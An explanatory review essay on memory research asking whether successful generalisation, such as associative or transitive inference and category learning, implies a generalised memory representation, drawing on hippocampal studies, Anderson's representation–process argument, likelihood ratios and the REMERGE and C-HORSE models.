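# Does successful generalisation show a generalised representation? Inferring mechanism from transfer performance

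## What counts as a generalisation, and what would a generalised representation be?

In the study of memory, generalisation means using past experience to respond correctly to something new. Researchers disagree about what has to be in memory for this to happen.

Zeithamova, Schlichting and Preston (2012), in *The hippocampus and inferential reasoning*, give an everyday example. Someone sees an unfamiliar man come out of the house next door, which has recently changed hands, to walk a Great Dane. Several days later, they see a woman with the same dog in the park. They may well conclude that the man and the woman are a couple and that she lives next door too. If a letter for that house is then misdelivered, they can hand it to her, even though they have never seen her with the man or near the house.

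The neighbour could have made the connection at either of two times, and would behave the same way in both cases. The dog in the park may have reminded the neighbour of the man, so that the memory of the woman was linked to him and to the house from the start. Psychologists would say this link was made at *encoding*, when a memory is formed. Or the neighbour may have remembered the two walks as unrelated until the letter arrived, and linked them only at *retrieval*, when a memory is used.

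A *generalisation judgement* is a behavioural response to an untaught case that is correct given what the person learned. A *generalised representation* is a stored memory that itself expresses what several experiences have in common or how they connect. Handing over the letter is a generalisation judgement. The neighbour may or may not also have a generalised representation, which would be a single memory joining man, dog and woman.

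### The four main tasks

The park scene is a flawed test of inference, since the woman might be a dog-walker. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides beforehand which answer is right. Participants learn some facts or pairings directly, the *premises*, and then take *inference trials*, which test a relation they never studied.

The task most like the dog story is *associative inference*, in which participants learn A with B and B with C, then answer a question about A and C. Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026) used this task in *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*, a study mainly about false memory (DRM is a word-list test that induces false memories). They showed people 72 pairs of pictures, each twice, including coffee with a blanket and the blanket with cherries. They then explained how the pairs overlapped, showed the coffee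 again, and asked which of three objects was linked to it through a shared partner. They scored an inference trial only if the participant remembered both original pairs, because errors caused by forgetting a pair have little to do with inference.

Rats can do a version of this inference task with smells, which *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) compares with the human version. Given smell A, the rat earns a reward for choosing B over Y, and given B, for choosing C over Z. On the inference trial, it gets A and has to choose between C and Z. Human participants typically learn many pairs, seeing each briefly one to three times, and are usually told what the test will involve. Rats learn two sets over many repetitions and several days, and can't be given instructions. Rats and humans may therefore learn the pairs differently, even though the two designs have the same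 structure.

*Acquired equivalence* is the tendency to treat two things alike once they have shown something in common. In Taylor and colleagues' example, Barry and Susan both like hiking, and Barry also likes rock-climbing, so Susan probably does too. Warner and colleagues' participants learned from feedback which scenes various faces "prefer". Face 1 and Face 2 both prefer Scene 1, and Face 1 also prefers Scene 2. On the inference trial, Face 2 appears with Scene 2 and one other scene, and choosing Scene 2 counts as generalising. The premises don't guarantee that choice, just as Susan may like hiking but be afraid of heights. A "correct" choice here is one that fits the pattern, and the researchers measured how often people made it.

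*Transitive inference* does have a compelling answer. Someone told that Abuja is generally hotter than Beirut, and Beirut hotter than Carlisle, can infer that Abuja is hotter than Carlisle. This example comes from *Hippocampal and medial prefrontal cortices encode structural task representations* (Berens and Bird, 2022). Participants in that study saw two computer-generated buildings, one of which hid virtual gold, and learned by trial and error which wall texture marked the right one. Six premises (A over B, B over C, and so on to F over G) implied a ranking of seven textures. The inference trials then paired textures that had never appeared together, such as B and D, and gave no feedback.

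Berens and Bird kept A and G out of those trials. During training A always won and G always lost, so a participant who remembered only that could pick A over any rival without knowing the ranking. A new pair therefore doesn't always require inference. B and D, by contrast, had each won against one neighbour and lost to the other.

In *category learning* the premises are examples. Warner and colleagues' participants sorted eight cartoon animals into two categories over 224 trials, with feedback. The animals varied in eight features with two values each, such as yellow or grey, clawed or webbed feet, and head up or head forward. One animal was the prototype, or ideal member, of category A, and its opposite on every feature was the prototype of category B. Any other animal belonged with the prototype it shared more features with. The test included 48 new animals and the two prototypes, which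 had not appeared in training. Sorting one of these correctly is the generalisation judgement.

Taylor and colleagues call transfer between things that look alike similarity-based, as when a new cartoon animal resembles the old ones. They call transfer along learned links relational, as with coffee and cherries, which do not look alike and are connected only by an arbitrary pairing with a blanket. Their example of similarity-based transfer is a person who is bitten by a stranger's German Shepherd and then grows anxious around other large dogs, but not around the neighbour's chihuahua. Their relational example is an experiment in which Brogden showed dogs a light together with a bell and later paired the bell alone with a shock, after which the dogs reacted to the light as well. Usage is unsettled, and many specialists in animal learning would call only the German Shepherd case generalisation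 and Brogden's result "transfer", but both kinds fit the definition of a generalisation judgement.

Whether a generalisation counts as correct can depend on the experimenter's rule. In a 1998 experiment by Shanks and Darby, which Taylor and colleagues describe, people predicted allergic reactions to foods eaten singly or in pairs. The training followed an unstated rule that foods had opposite effects alone and in combination. Some participants, having learned that a food caused a reaction by itself, predicted a reaction to an untaught pair containing it. Others had noticed the rule and predicted none. Both groups applied what they had learned to a new case, but only the second group's answer followed the rule.

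### The hippocampus

The hippocampus is a structure deep in the temporal lobes. According to *Scenes, Spaces, and Memory Traces*, it became linked to memory for personal experience after surgeons removed it and the surrounding tissue to control the epilepsy of a patient, HM, which left him profoundly amnesic. It matters to this debate because it seems to be involved both in remembering episodes, which requires keeping them apart, and in learning their common structure, which requires integrating them (Singh and Schapiro, 2026, *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*).

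Damage to the hippocampus typically spares the premises but impairs the inference. In one experiment that Zeithamova and colleagues review, researchers cut rats' hippocampus off from its connecting pathways before training. The rats still learned the premises of a ranking. They did badly on untrained pairs from the middle of the ranking but chose perfectly between the two end items, which they had also never seen together. Because the damage came before training, the result does not show whether the rats failed to link the premises at encoding or to combine them at retrieval.

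### What the memory would have to contain

For each task one can state what a generalised representation would hold, and what memory would hold without one.

| Task | With a generalised representation | With separate memories only |
|---|---|---|
| Associative inference | Coffee, blanket and cherries joined in one memory | Coffee–blanket; blanket–cherries |
| Acquired equivalence | Two faces grouped together, along with both scenes | Three separate face–scene pairs |
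| Transitive inference | A single ranking from A to G | Six separate comparisons of neighbours |
| Category learning | An average or ideal animal for each category | The eight training animals |

The middle column mixes two different kinds of representation. A memory that joins coffee, blanket and cherries can keep every element and add a connection, whereas an average animal omits detail. A schema, a framework of knowledge that captures what recurs across experiences, also omits detail. In Zeithamova and colleagues' example, a restaurant schema includes ordering from a menu and paying the bill, but not the evening when the waiter spilled the water. They considered it unknown whether linked memories lose detail in the same way.

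In the brain, a generalised representation of the linking kind would presumably show up as overlap between memories. *The hippocampus and memory integration* (2019) reverses the order of the dog story, with the woman in the park first and the man in town a few days later. Neurons active together in the park form connections that code the woman with her dog. According to the idea of memory integration, the brain stores related experiences in overlapping form, so the later memory of the man shares part of that network.

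How general a memory is depends on what one compares it with. Taylor and colleagues ask whether the neighbour's dog is one remembered example of the category "dogs" or whether every meeting with it is a separate example. Each glimpse of the dog produces a slightly different image on the retina, so a memory of "the neighbour's dog" is specific compared with the category but already abstract compared with any single glimpse. Recognising a Great Dane in the park as the neighbour's dog may well require a memory of this sort. To ask whether a representation is generalised, one therefore has to say which experiences it generalises over. This is easy in laboratory tasks because the experimenter has listed the experiences.

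### One word, several meanings

Taylor and colleagues attribute part of the confusion in this field to the word "generalisation". It can mean a behaviour, the successful response to a new case. It can also mean a kind of stored memory, as it does for researchers who think that people integrate memories as they learn, so that an inference trial may need only simple recall. Sleep researchers mostly mean a process in which specific memories become more general overnight, with no behaviour to observe while it happens. Others mean a computation that a person performs on several memories at test. Two laboratories can therefore both report "generalisation" when one has recorded a choice between pictures and the other a change during sleep. Taylor and colleagues use the word only for the behaviour.

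They then give three possible explanations for a correct answer, such as when a participant sees the coffee and picks the cherries. She may have linked the two while learning, because the blanket reminded her of the coffee as she studied the cherries. This is *integrative encoding*, and at test she only has to recall the link. Alternatively, she may have kept the two pairs separate in memory and combined them only when the question came, which is *on-demand integration*. In that case, answering has turned specific memories into general knowledge, and she may leave the experiment with a generalised representation that she did not have when the test began. Or she may have gone from coffee to blanket and then from blanket to cherries, recalling one specific memory after the other, without ever forming a generalised representation.

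A similar argument arises in category learning. Prototype models classify a new animal by its similarity to a stored average or ideal, while exemplar models classify it by its summed similarity to remembered examples. Fear researchers face the same difficulty. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* concludes that one can find the true mechanism only by excluding every other mechanism that could produce the same behaviour.

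### From a dispute to a truce

Taylor and colleagues originally set out to decide whether people generalise from summary representations that integrate several experiences, or work out the answer on the fly from separate memories. Their project was a "generative adversarial collaboration", a joint project meant to bring opposing views together. They say that their own individual papers leaned one way or the other.

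All six ended by agreeing that both accounts probably hold, along with several others, and that the mechanisms may run in parallel. Their agreement is not experimental evidence, but some data supported it, since several studies had found signs of both integrative encoding and on-the-fly inference within the same task. Five years later Singh and Schapiro take much the same view. They distinguish retrieval-based linking from two ways of integrating during learning, think the hippocampus probably uses all three under different conditions, and ask when it uses each.

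Taylor and colleagues also left open whether the tasks measure the same ability, and proposed giving all of them to a large number of people. Researchers have since done something close to that. According to an abstract for a Cognitive Neuroscience Society meeting, eight generalisation tasks given to about 200 people all reflected a single underlying factor, distinct from memory for specifics. Warner and colleagues, with 202 participants, combined two category tasks, acquired equivalence and associative inference into one generalisation score, and four tests of memory for detail into another. The two scores correlated at r = .66. People who generalise well on one task tend to do so on the others, and they also tend to remember details well. A common factor does not show whether integrated or separate memories produce the scores. The correlation with memory for detail would be expected if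 people often generalise by recalling specific episodes, as Warner and colleagues suspect, although attentiveness could also produce some of it.

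## Why does a correct answer not reveal how it was produced?

Choosing C when shown A does not show that people joined A, B and C in a single memory while learning. A joined memory would lead them to choose C, but something else could too. The neighbour with the misdelivered letter, for example, could have worked out the connection on the doorstep. Inferring a generalised representation from a correct answer usually involves this mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent.

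Taken alone, this objection proves too much. Scientists reason from successful predictions to theories all the time, and a result can support a theory without proving it. How much support it gives depends on how probable the same result would have been under a rival theory. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result given a joined memory ÷ probability of the result given separate memories

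The updated odds on a theory are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into ten to one, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the performance. Researchers who find that people generalise well therefore still have to ask how well the same people would have done with only separate memories.

### Two accounts of the same scores

Banino, Koster and colleagues (2016) tested associative inference in *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization*. Participants studied overlapping pairs of objects, A with B and B with C. On each test trial, they saw one object and chose which of two others went with it. In the first experiment, they knew in advance that they would also have to connect A with C. They were right on 93% of A–B trials, 89% of B–C trials and 83% of A–C trials.

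With two options, a guess is right half the time. Suppose participants either remember a pair and answer correctly, or do not remember it and guess. If they remember a proportion r of the pairs, their accuracy is p = r + (1 − r)/2, so r = 2p − 1. By this formula, they remembered 86% of the A–B pairs and 78% of the B–C pairs.

Now suppose they stored the pairs separately and went from A to B to C at the test, which requires remembering both pairs. If remembering one pair is independent of remembering the other, they remember both for 0.86 × 0.78 = 67% of the triplets and guess on the remaining 33%. Chaining would therefore give an accuracy of 0.835 on the A–C trials. The observed accuracy was 0.83, and Banino and colleagues put the credible range at 0.81 to 0.86.

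If participants instead formed a single A–B–C memory for 66% of the triplets and guessed on the rest, without ever chaining separate memories, they would score 0.66 + 0.34/2 = 0.83. The premise scores would also fit if participants remembered only one pair from most of the other triplets.

| | Separate memories, chained at test | One joined memory |
|---|---|---|
| Triplets with everything needed to get from A to C | 67% | 66% |
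| Triplets with A–B only | 19% | 20% |
| Triplets with B–C only | 11% | 12% |
| Triplets with neither pair | 3% | 2% |
| Predicted accuracy, A–B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Predicted accuracy, B–C | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Predicted accuracy, A–C | 0.835 | 0.83 |

The joined-memory account can predict the A–C score from the premise scores alone, just as chaining does. A learner can link C to A during study only by remembering A–B at that moment and also taking in B–C. If the probabilities of these are again 0.86 and 0.78, joined memories form for 67% of the triplets and the predicted score is again 0.835. Both accounts multiply the same two probabilities, joined memory at study and chaining at test. So although the earlier figure of 66% was derived from the A–C score itself, chaining gains no support from predicting 0.835 without that score.

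If a participant gets 17 of 20 A–C questions right, that score is strong evidence that they learned something, because it is about 200 times as probable under a joined memory with 83% accuracy as under guessing. But it is only 0.99 times as probable under the joined memory as under chaining with 83.5% accuracy, so it barely distinguishes the two. Using accuracy alone, it would take more than 20,000 answers to expect odds of ten to one between them.

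The arithmetic is only illustrative. Memories are often partial, and people with good memories tend to remember both pairs, which would push the chaining prediction above 0.835. The formula also treats a correct A–B answer as a sign that the participant remembers that pair, which again infers how an answer was produced from its being correct. Taylor and colleagues point out that people often rely on generalisation even for items they have studied heavily. In Banino and colleagues' test, participants could choose B for A because they knew that the two belonged together, without remembering having seen them side by side, so the researchers tested that memory separately.

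The simple sum fails in their second experiment. Participants studied all the pairs before any test, did not know that A–C questions were coming, and were told to keep the pairs as separate as possible. They scored 0.89 on A–B, 0.80 on B–C and 0.66 on A–C. The formula gives recall of 78% for A–B and 60% for B–C, so they remembered both pairs for 47% of the triplets. Chaining therefore predicts an A–C score of 0.73, which is above the credible range of 0.62 to 0.69. To fit the result, chaining needs an extra parameter, the probability that someone who remembers both pairs combines them when asked. Setting it to 0.68 gives the observed score.

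The shortfall is a problem for the joined-memory account as well as for separate memories. To produce 0.66, the joined-memory account needs joined memories for 32% of the triplets. If participants remembered only one pair from each of the others, they would need A–B alone for 46% and B–C alone for 28%, which brings the total to an impossible 106%. Some triplets must therefore have left both pairs in memory with no link between them. If the two pairs are independent, these make up about 15% of all triplets. On the chaining account, the same 15% are the triplets for which people remembered both pairs but failed to combine them. Both explanations are plausible, since people who try to keep pairs apart may link fewer of them during study, and people who do not expect a question may be worse at answering it.

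### Trading representation against process

The same problem arose in the 1970s, when psychologists debated whether people store visual images as something like pictures or as propositions, which are abstract statements such as "the knight attacks the king". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the question. A representation affects behaviour only when some process uses it, so an experiment always tests the two together. A theorist can therefore change one and still predict the same behaviour by changing the other.

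Anderson's proof divides a theory into three operations. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns one internal representation into another. Decoding, D, turns the result into a response. Suppose a rival theory uses a different kind of representation, and a function f translates every representation in the original theory into a distinct one in the rival, so the translation can be reversed. The rival can then copy the original step by step. In place of T, it translates back, applies T and translates forward again. In place of D, it translates back and applies D. Every stimulus leads to the same response in both theories. If each step also takes the same time in both, the reaction times match too.

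Anderson used an example to argue that the rival theory need not be the original in disguise. In an experiment by Cooper and Shepard, people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. On a picture theory, they rotate a grid of filled and empty squares in small steps until it is upright, then compare it with a stored letter. On a propositional theory, they hold a list of statements about the letter's lines, their lengths and their angles to its axis. Rotating the letter changes only the angles in this list, so people can adjust those by a small amount at each step, without the roundabout process of translating the list into a grid, rotating it and translating it back. Anderson thought it no more arbitrary to assume small, slow changes in an angle than small, slow rotations of a picture.

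The proof holds only if the rival preserves every distinction that the original makes. A joined A–B–C memory meets this condition if it also records which objects appeared together. It then holds the same information as two separate pairs and, with suitable processes, could give the same answers to any question. A joined memory that has lost this record does not meet the condition, because the learner can no longer tell whether A and C appeared together. Whether the two accounts differ in behaviour therefore depends on what information one thinks integration discards.

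Frederick Hayes-Roth criticised Anderson on roughly this point in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978). He accepted that Anderson had proved a theorem but denied that it supported Anderson's conclusions. The fallacies he listed included the claim that behavioural data cannot distinguish rival models and the assumption that an invertible function links their corresponding states. He had a point about the theorem's scope, because it does not cover theories that store different amounts of information. For example, one theory might store an average animal and another a set of eight remembered animals. Many different sets of animals have the same average, so nobody can recover the set from the average.

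Imitation is still possible in one direction, however, because someone who remembers all eight animals can work out the average whenever a question calls for it. MINERVA 2, the computer model in Hintzman's (1986) *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, works along these lines. It stores a separate trace of every experience. A cue activates all the traces at once, each according to its similarity to the cue, and the model responds with their sum. Given the name of a category, it returns something like the category's prototype, although it has no prototype in memory. A person who had stored a prototype would give much the same answer.

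Lawrence Barsalou argues that an abstraction may include how features go together as well as how common each one is. Such an abstraction could also lead people to favour a new case that resembles one particular old case, over and above its resemblance to the average, which researchers often take as a sign of stored examples. Barsalou made the argument in a 1990 chapter on the indistinguishability of exemplar memory and abstraction, and *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* (Barsalou, 2016) restates the main idea.

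Suppose half the animals in a category are yellow with clawed feet and half are grey with webbed feet. If a summary lists only how common each feature is, a yellow animal with webbed feet fits it as well as a yellow one with claws. Someone who remembers the actual animals will prefer the one with claws, but so will someone who has forgotten every animal and kept only a summary that includes the fact that yellow goes with claws. With enough of these correlations, the summary becomes a complete table of which combinations occurred and how often. It is then hard to say how it differs from a memory of the animals, except that it leaves out the occasions on which one saw them.

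A description can also fit people's answers well without matching anything in their heads. Some theories of categorisation use a decision bound, a line through the space of possible stimuli with one response on each side. For Taylor and colleagues, the bound is a convenient way to describe what participants do and need not exist as such in the brain. The same caution applies to a prototype, or to a ranking from A to G, when the only evidence for it is that it fits the answers.

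### Simplicity

When the accounts fit equally well, it is hard to choose the simpler one because each side can claim to be simpler. A prototype takes up less memory than a hundred remembered examples, but exemplar theorists can answer that people remember particular experiences anyway, so their theory needs no extra process for extracting an average. Prototypes regain the advantage when a new case arrives. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* notes that comparing an item with a large set of examples takes more complex processing than comparing it with one prototype. There is a similar trade-off between integrative encoding, which makes links early that the person may never need, and on-demand integration, which leaves the answer to be worked out when it is needed.

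Anderson ran into the same problem with imagery, and called parsimony "an unfortunately subjective concept". A single propositional code looked simpler to him because one set of psychological laws would cover both words and pictures, but considering efficiency led him to the opposite view. The programming language INTERLISP had begun with only lists, and its designers added arrays and strings because lists handled some kinds of information very inefficiently. By analogy, he found it compelling that people should have separate codes for spatial, verbal and abstract information.

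Simplicity does have a narrower use in judging whether a second mechanism is needed. Homa and colleagues found that people's classifications departed from the predictions of a pure exemplar model, and argued that people must also be abstracting prototypes. They never fitted a model with both. *Evaluation of exemplar-based generalization and the abstraction of categorical information* compares the pure exemplar model with a mixed one and finds no consistent reason to add the prototype. This weakens Homa and colleagues' argument, but it does not show that their participants had no prototypes, since a mixed model may describe what people do even if it fits no better than a pure one.

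### Whether indistinguishable accounts differ

One could argue that two accounts that predict the same behaviour are one account in two notations, which would leave nothing to argue about. Anderson had some sympathy with this view. He called the distinction between two theories "almost meaningless" where their operations match step for step. He even found such equivalence comforting, because a model with many equivalents has more ways of being true. He also thought that psychologists would do better to build a model that accounted for the data than to search for the only true one. Such a model can still make wrong predictions, and its equivalents would then be wrong too.

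This is a reasonable attitude towards theories that agree on every possible observation. Chaining and a joined memory agree on how often people choose C, but they can predict different results on other measures. If something wipes out the memory of A–B after learning, a person who relies on it to reach C will fail, whereas a person with a direct link between A and C might not. They also link A to C at different times and may leave different traces in the brain.

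Adding a measure makes it harder for one theory to imitate another, but it may not settle which is right, since Anderson's argument covers reaction times as well as choices. In some studies, for example, people seemed to match pictures equally fast however complex they were, but took longer over more complex verbal material. A theory with a single code could reproduce this by assuming that people process verbal material more slowly than they could. Anderson considered such an assumption "outrageously inefficient". A theorist can defend almost any representation against one awkward result by adding an assumption, but after several such additions there is little reason to believe in it.

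Anderson was not pessimistic about physiology, at least in principle. He thought that if one opened the brain and saw a grid of activity that matched a picture, it would be unreasonable to keep doubting the picture theory, but he did not expect to see anything like that. The brain data of his day mostly showed that the right hemisphere did better on spatial tasks and the left on verbal ones. This could be because the hemispheres store information in different formats, but it could equally be because they use the same format and run different procedures on it.

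### When failure is evidence

Failing an inference trial also does not show that someone lacks a generalised representation, because they may have one and not use it. Barsalou quotes a similar argument from Kemmerer about the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that itself names a colour. The word often interferes with naming the ink, but not always, and Kemmerer says that nobody should conclude from the exceptions that colour is no part of what "red" means. He was defending the idea that the meaning of an action verb includes information about movement, even though the brain's motor areas do not always respond to the verb.

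The likelihood ratio also applies to failures. Suppose that someone without a joined memory can only guess, and so fails half the time. Someone who has a joined memory, uses it on 90% of trials and guesses on the rest will fail 5% of the time, so a single failure counts ten to one against the joined memory. If they use it on only 40% of trials, they fail 30% of the time, and a failure counts less than two to one. A failure is therefore informative only when there is good reason to think that someone with the representation would have passed. At a minimum, participants must remember the premises and understand the question. It also helps to show that people who have the representation pass the same test.

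Casale and colleagues came close to this in a categorisation experiment that Taylor and colleagues describe. In tasks of this kind, people might learn to press one button for short, steep lines and another for long, shallow ones. They then see lines that are even shorter and steeper, or even longer and shallower, so the correct buttons stay the same but the lines fall outside the training range. Learners who have only attached responses to the kinds of line they saw should struggle to classify the new ones. People did struggle when the categories were hard to put into words, and other researchers later found the same in macaques and pigeons. When the rule was easy to state, people applied it to the new lines.

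The failure is informative here because a theory had predicted it and because the people with a rule showed that learners could handle lines outside the training range. The others may still have learned a boundary but been unable to apply it so far from their examples. Some researchers also doubt that a separate rule-based system exists.

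## When is the link between two experiences made: during learning or when the question is asked?

A joined memory and a set of separate memories can produce the same scores, but they differ in when A is linked to C. Someone who has studied coffee (A) with a blanket (B), and the blanket with cherries (C), could link coffee to cherries while studying the second pair, gradually as both pairs recur, overnight, or only when a question requires it. Researchers have proposed a mechanism for each possibility.

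### Linking while studying the second pair

Integrative encoding begins with retrieval. The learner has already stored coffee with the blanket. When the blanket reappears beside the cherries, it acts as a partial cue, and the hippocampus restores the rest of the older memory, a process called *pattern completion*. The memory of coffee is now active while the learner sees the blanket and cherries, and the learner stores all three together.

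Acquired equivalence could work the same way. Kumaran and McClelland (2012), in *Generalization Through the Recurrent Interaction of Episodic Memories*, describe an experiment by Shohamy and Wagner, who taught people which scenes went with which faces by showing them each combination eight times in a mixed order. Shohamy and Wagner suggested that seeing Face 2 with Scene 1 reminded people of Face 1, which had also appeared with that scene, and that people who generalised well had stored the two faces and their scenes as one memory. These people would then need only that memory to choose Face 1's other scene for Face 2.

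Whether an older memory merges with a new one may depend on how strongly it is reactivated during learning. Ritvo, Nguyen and colleagues, in *A neural network model of differentiation and integration of competing memories*, simulated a learner who has studied a blanket with coffee and then studies the blanket with cherries. If coffee stays inactive in the network during the second pairing, its memory does not change. If coffee becomes moderately active, learning weakens the connections of the units it shares with cherries, and the two memories move apart. If coffee becomes strongly active, learning strengthens those connections, and the memories grow more alike.

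Ritvo and colleagues used the network to simulate an experiment by Chanales and colleagues. People learned pairs of objects that differed only in colour, with a different face for each object. Later they saw each face and picked its object's colour on a colour wheel. When the two colours were 24 degrees apart, people remembered them as further apart than they were. They remembered the colours accurately at 48 degrees, and the distortion was also absent at 6 degrees. The network reproduces this pattern, although Ritvo and colleagues built in the starting memories and set the parameters by hand. If the brain follows a similar rule, being reminded of coffee could sometimes make coffee and cherries harder to connect.

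Another account is that context links experiences during learning. In the temporal context model, which Howard and colleagues applied to inference, people store each item with a mental context that drifts slowly and carries traces of recent items. When the blanket reappears with the cherries, it brings back the context in which it appeared with coffee, and the learner stores the cherries with that context. Coffee and cherries then have overlapping codes, even though the learner has no single memory of all three objects.

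### Overlap that builds up slowly

C-HORSE, a model of the hippocampus that Singh and Schapiro review, can link coffee to cherries even if seeing the cherries never brings coffee to mind. The model builds on the two routes that carry signals to a region called CA1 from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input.

The longer route passes through the dentate gyrus and then a region called CA3. The dentate gyrus has far more cells than the area that sends it input, and strong inhibition means only 1 or 2% of them are active at any moment, so similar experiences tend to activate different cells. This process is called pattern separation. Connections on this route change quickly and can store an episode after one exposure. The shorter route runs directly from the entorhinal cortex to CA1. Its connections change more slowly, and similar inputs produce similar patterns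 of activity there.

In the model, the shorter route links the objects during learning. Coffee and blanket together activate a group of CA1 units, and learning slightly strengthens the connections between those units and both objects. Later, the blanket activates some of the same units while the cherries are present, so the cherries gain weak connections to them too. After many repetitions, coffee and cherries activate overlapping groups of units. Showing coffee at test produces a pattern that already resembles the pattern for cherries, so the inference needs no further step.

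This overlap also makes memories vulnerable. Both pairs use the same connections, so studying the blanket and cherries many times in a row can overwrite what those connections stored about the blanket and coffee. Mixing the two pairs during study lets the connections settle on values that suit both. Singh and Schapiro think the shorter route can pick up regularities in minutes or hours, while the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, takes days to years.

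Nakashiba and colleagues found some support for this difference in speed by blocking the connection from CA3 to CA1 in mice, which cut CA1 off from the longer route. The mice were poor at remembering a place where they had received a single shock, but over several days they learned the location of a hidden platform in a pool of water as fast as normal mice. Apparently, then, the shorter route can learn gradually without the longer one. Neither task required an inference, so the experiment does not show whether the shorter route also forms links like the one between coffee and cherries.

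C-HORSE can combine separate memories at test through its longer route, but it cannot yet store a new memory together with an older one that it has just reactivated. Singh and Schapiro know of no model that includes all three of integrative encoding, slow overlap and on-demand integration.

### Joining memories during rest

A link could also form while the learner rests. When a rat rests after running through a maze, cells in its hippocampus that fired one after another during the run often fire again in sequence, but in about a tenth of a second. Neuroscientists call this *replay*. Buzsáki proposed that this compression brings events that were tens of seconds apart close enough together for connections to form between the cells that represent them. If the brain replayed coffee–blanket and blanket–cherries in quick succession, it could form a memory containing all three.

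Some replay does combine experiences. Gupta and colleagues trained rats to run in only one direction round a maze, so the rats never ran straight across the top from one side to the other. Some of the replays they recorded while the rats rested and ate followed this shortcut, and this happened more often than would be expected if forward and backward replays had been joined by chance. The hippocampus can evidently generate a sequence that no single experience contained, but we cannot tell from the recordings whether the rats stored the shortcut or would have taken it.

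In people, inference sometimes improves without further training. Ellenbogen and colleagues taught volunteers the neighbouring pairs from a ranking of six pictures, in an order designed to hide the ranking. Volunteers tested after 20 minutes knew about 90% of the taught pairs but performed at chance on untaught ones. Those tested after at least 12 hours, some of whom had slept in between, got 75% of the untaught pairs right. Ellenbogen and colleagues favoured the explanation that the brain had built a representation of the ranking during the interval.

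### Combining separate memories at test

Kumaran and McClelland developed the best-known model of on-demand integration, REMERGE, to show how the hippocampus could keep episodes apart and still support inference. The model deliberately simplifies by assuming perfectly separate codes, and it connects the memories through a loop.

REMERGE has three layers of units. The *feature layer* has one unit for each object. For a test with two sets of three objects, these are A, B, C and X, Y, Z. The *conjunctive layer* has one unit for each pair the person studied (A–B, B–C, X–Y and Y–Z), so it has no unit for A–C. The *response layer* has a unit for each object the person can choose. A pair unit excites the response unit for the later object in its pair, so B–C excites C.

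In the network, each object excites every pair that contains it, and each pair excites both of its objects, so what the network retrieves becomes part of its next input. Kumaran and McClelland link this loop to evidence that signals leaving the hippocampus can re-enter it through the entorhinal cortex.

The input to any unit is the weighted sum of the activity reaching it, plus a contribution from the screen:

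input = Σ (connection weight × activity of each connected unit) + 0.5 × s

Here s is 1 for an object on the screen and 0 otherwise. Activity builds up gradually because, at each step, the model combines 0.2 of the current input with 0.8 of the previous one. An object unit converts its input into a value between 0 and 1:

object activity = 1 / (1 + exp(−input / τ))

Pair units compete, because the activity of each depends on the inputs to all the others:

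pair activity = exp(input / τ) / (K^(1/τ) + Σ exp(input / τ))

The sum in the denominator covers every pair unit, so when one pair gains input, the others lose activity. The temperature parameter τ controls how strongly the pairs compete. At a low temperature one memory tends to dominate, while at a higher one several can stay active together. K allows for the possibility that the current input matches nothing in memory, and a larger K lowers the activity of all the pairs. Kumaran and McClelland call this constant C, but this report uses K to avoid confusion with object C.

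The response units use the same equation as the object units. If c and z are the final activities of the responses for C and Z, then

probability of choosing C = exp(c / β) / (exp(c / β) + exp(z / β))

where a larger β makes choices more random.

### One A–C trial, pass by pass

Suppose a participant sees A and has to choose between C and Z, so objects A, C and Z receive input from the screen. For a basic trial of this kind, Kumaran and McClelland set τ to 0.2, K to 1 and every connection weight to 1. The figures below come from a simplified calculation with those settings and β at 0.15, in which each layer responds in full before the next one updates. The original model instead averages gradually over 300 small steps.

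| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | After settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object B | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Object Y | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Pairs A–B and B–C (each) | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Pair Y–Z | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Probability of choosing C | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

On the first pass, A, C and Z rise to 0.92. B and Y have no input yet, so the equation gives them 0.5. The pairs A–B, B–C and Y–Z each contain one object from the screen, so they are equally active. B–C therefore supports C as strongly as Y–Z supports Z, and a network that stopped here would choose between C and Z at chance.

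On the second pass, the pairs send activity back to the objects. B receives activity from both A–B and B–C, but Y receives it almost only from Y–Z, because neither X nor Y is on the screen. B therefore becomes more active than Y, even though B is not on the screen either. This makes A–B and B–C a better match to the active objects than Y–Z, and they begin to win the competition.

By the third pass, Y–Z is losing activity, so it sends less to Y, and Y sends less back. B–C keeps gaining activity and drives the response for C. The network reaches the right answer without a unit for A–C or for the whole triplet. During the trial, the link between A and C consists of extra activity in B.

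A question about a taught pair needs less processing. If the participant sees A and must choose between B and Y, the A–B unit matches two objects on the screen. It reaches 0.74 on the first pass, while the units for the other pairs each reach 0.09. REMERGE therefore predicts that people will be slower to make an inference than to remember a pair, because inference depends on the loop.

The loop also depends on strong memories. If the weights are 0.3 instead of 1, A–B still settles well above the other pairs on the question about the taught pair, at 0.37 against about 0.2 for each of them. But on the A–C question, A–B and B–C settle at 0.28, barely above Y–Z at 0.26. Someone with weak memories could therefore answer questions about the pairs and still fail at inference.

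Kumaran and McClelland used this property to reinterpret differences between people. In a 2010 experiment, Zeithamova and Preston showed 23 people each pair of objects once. Twelve did better than chance on inference, averaging 73%, and the other eleven averaged 54%. Zeithamova and Preston suggested that the better group had formed integrated memories, but this group also remembered the original pairs better, at 85% against 77%. REMERGE reproduces both groups' scores using the same kind of memory, with a weight of 1.52 for the better group and 1.47 for the other. Kumaran and McClelland found such values by an informal search, so the fit shows that integrated memories aren't needed to explain the scores, though people may still have formed them.

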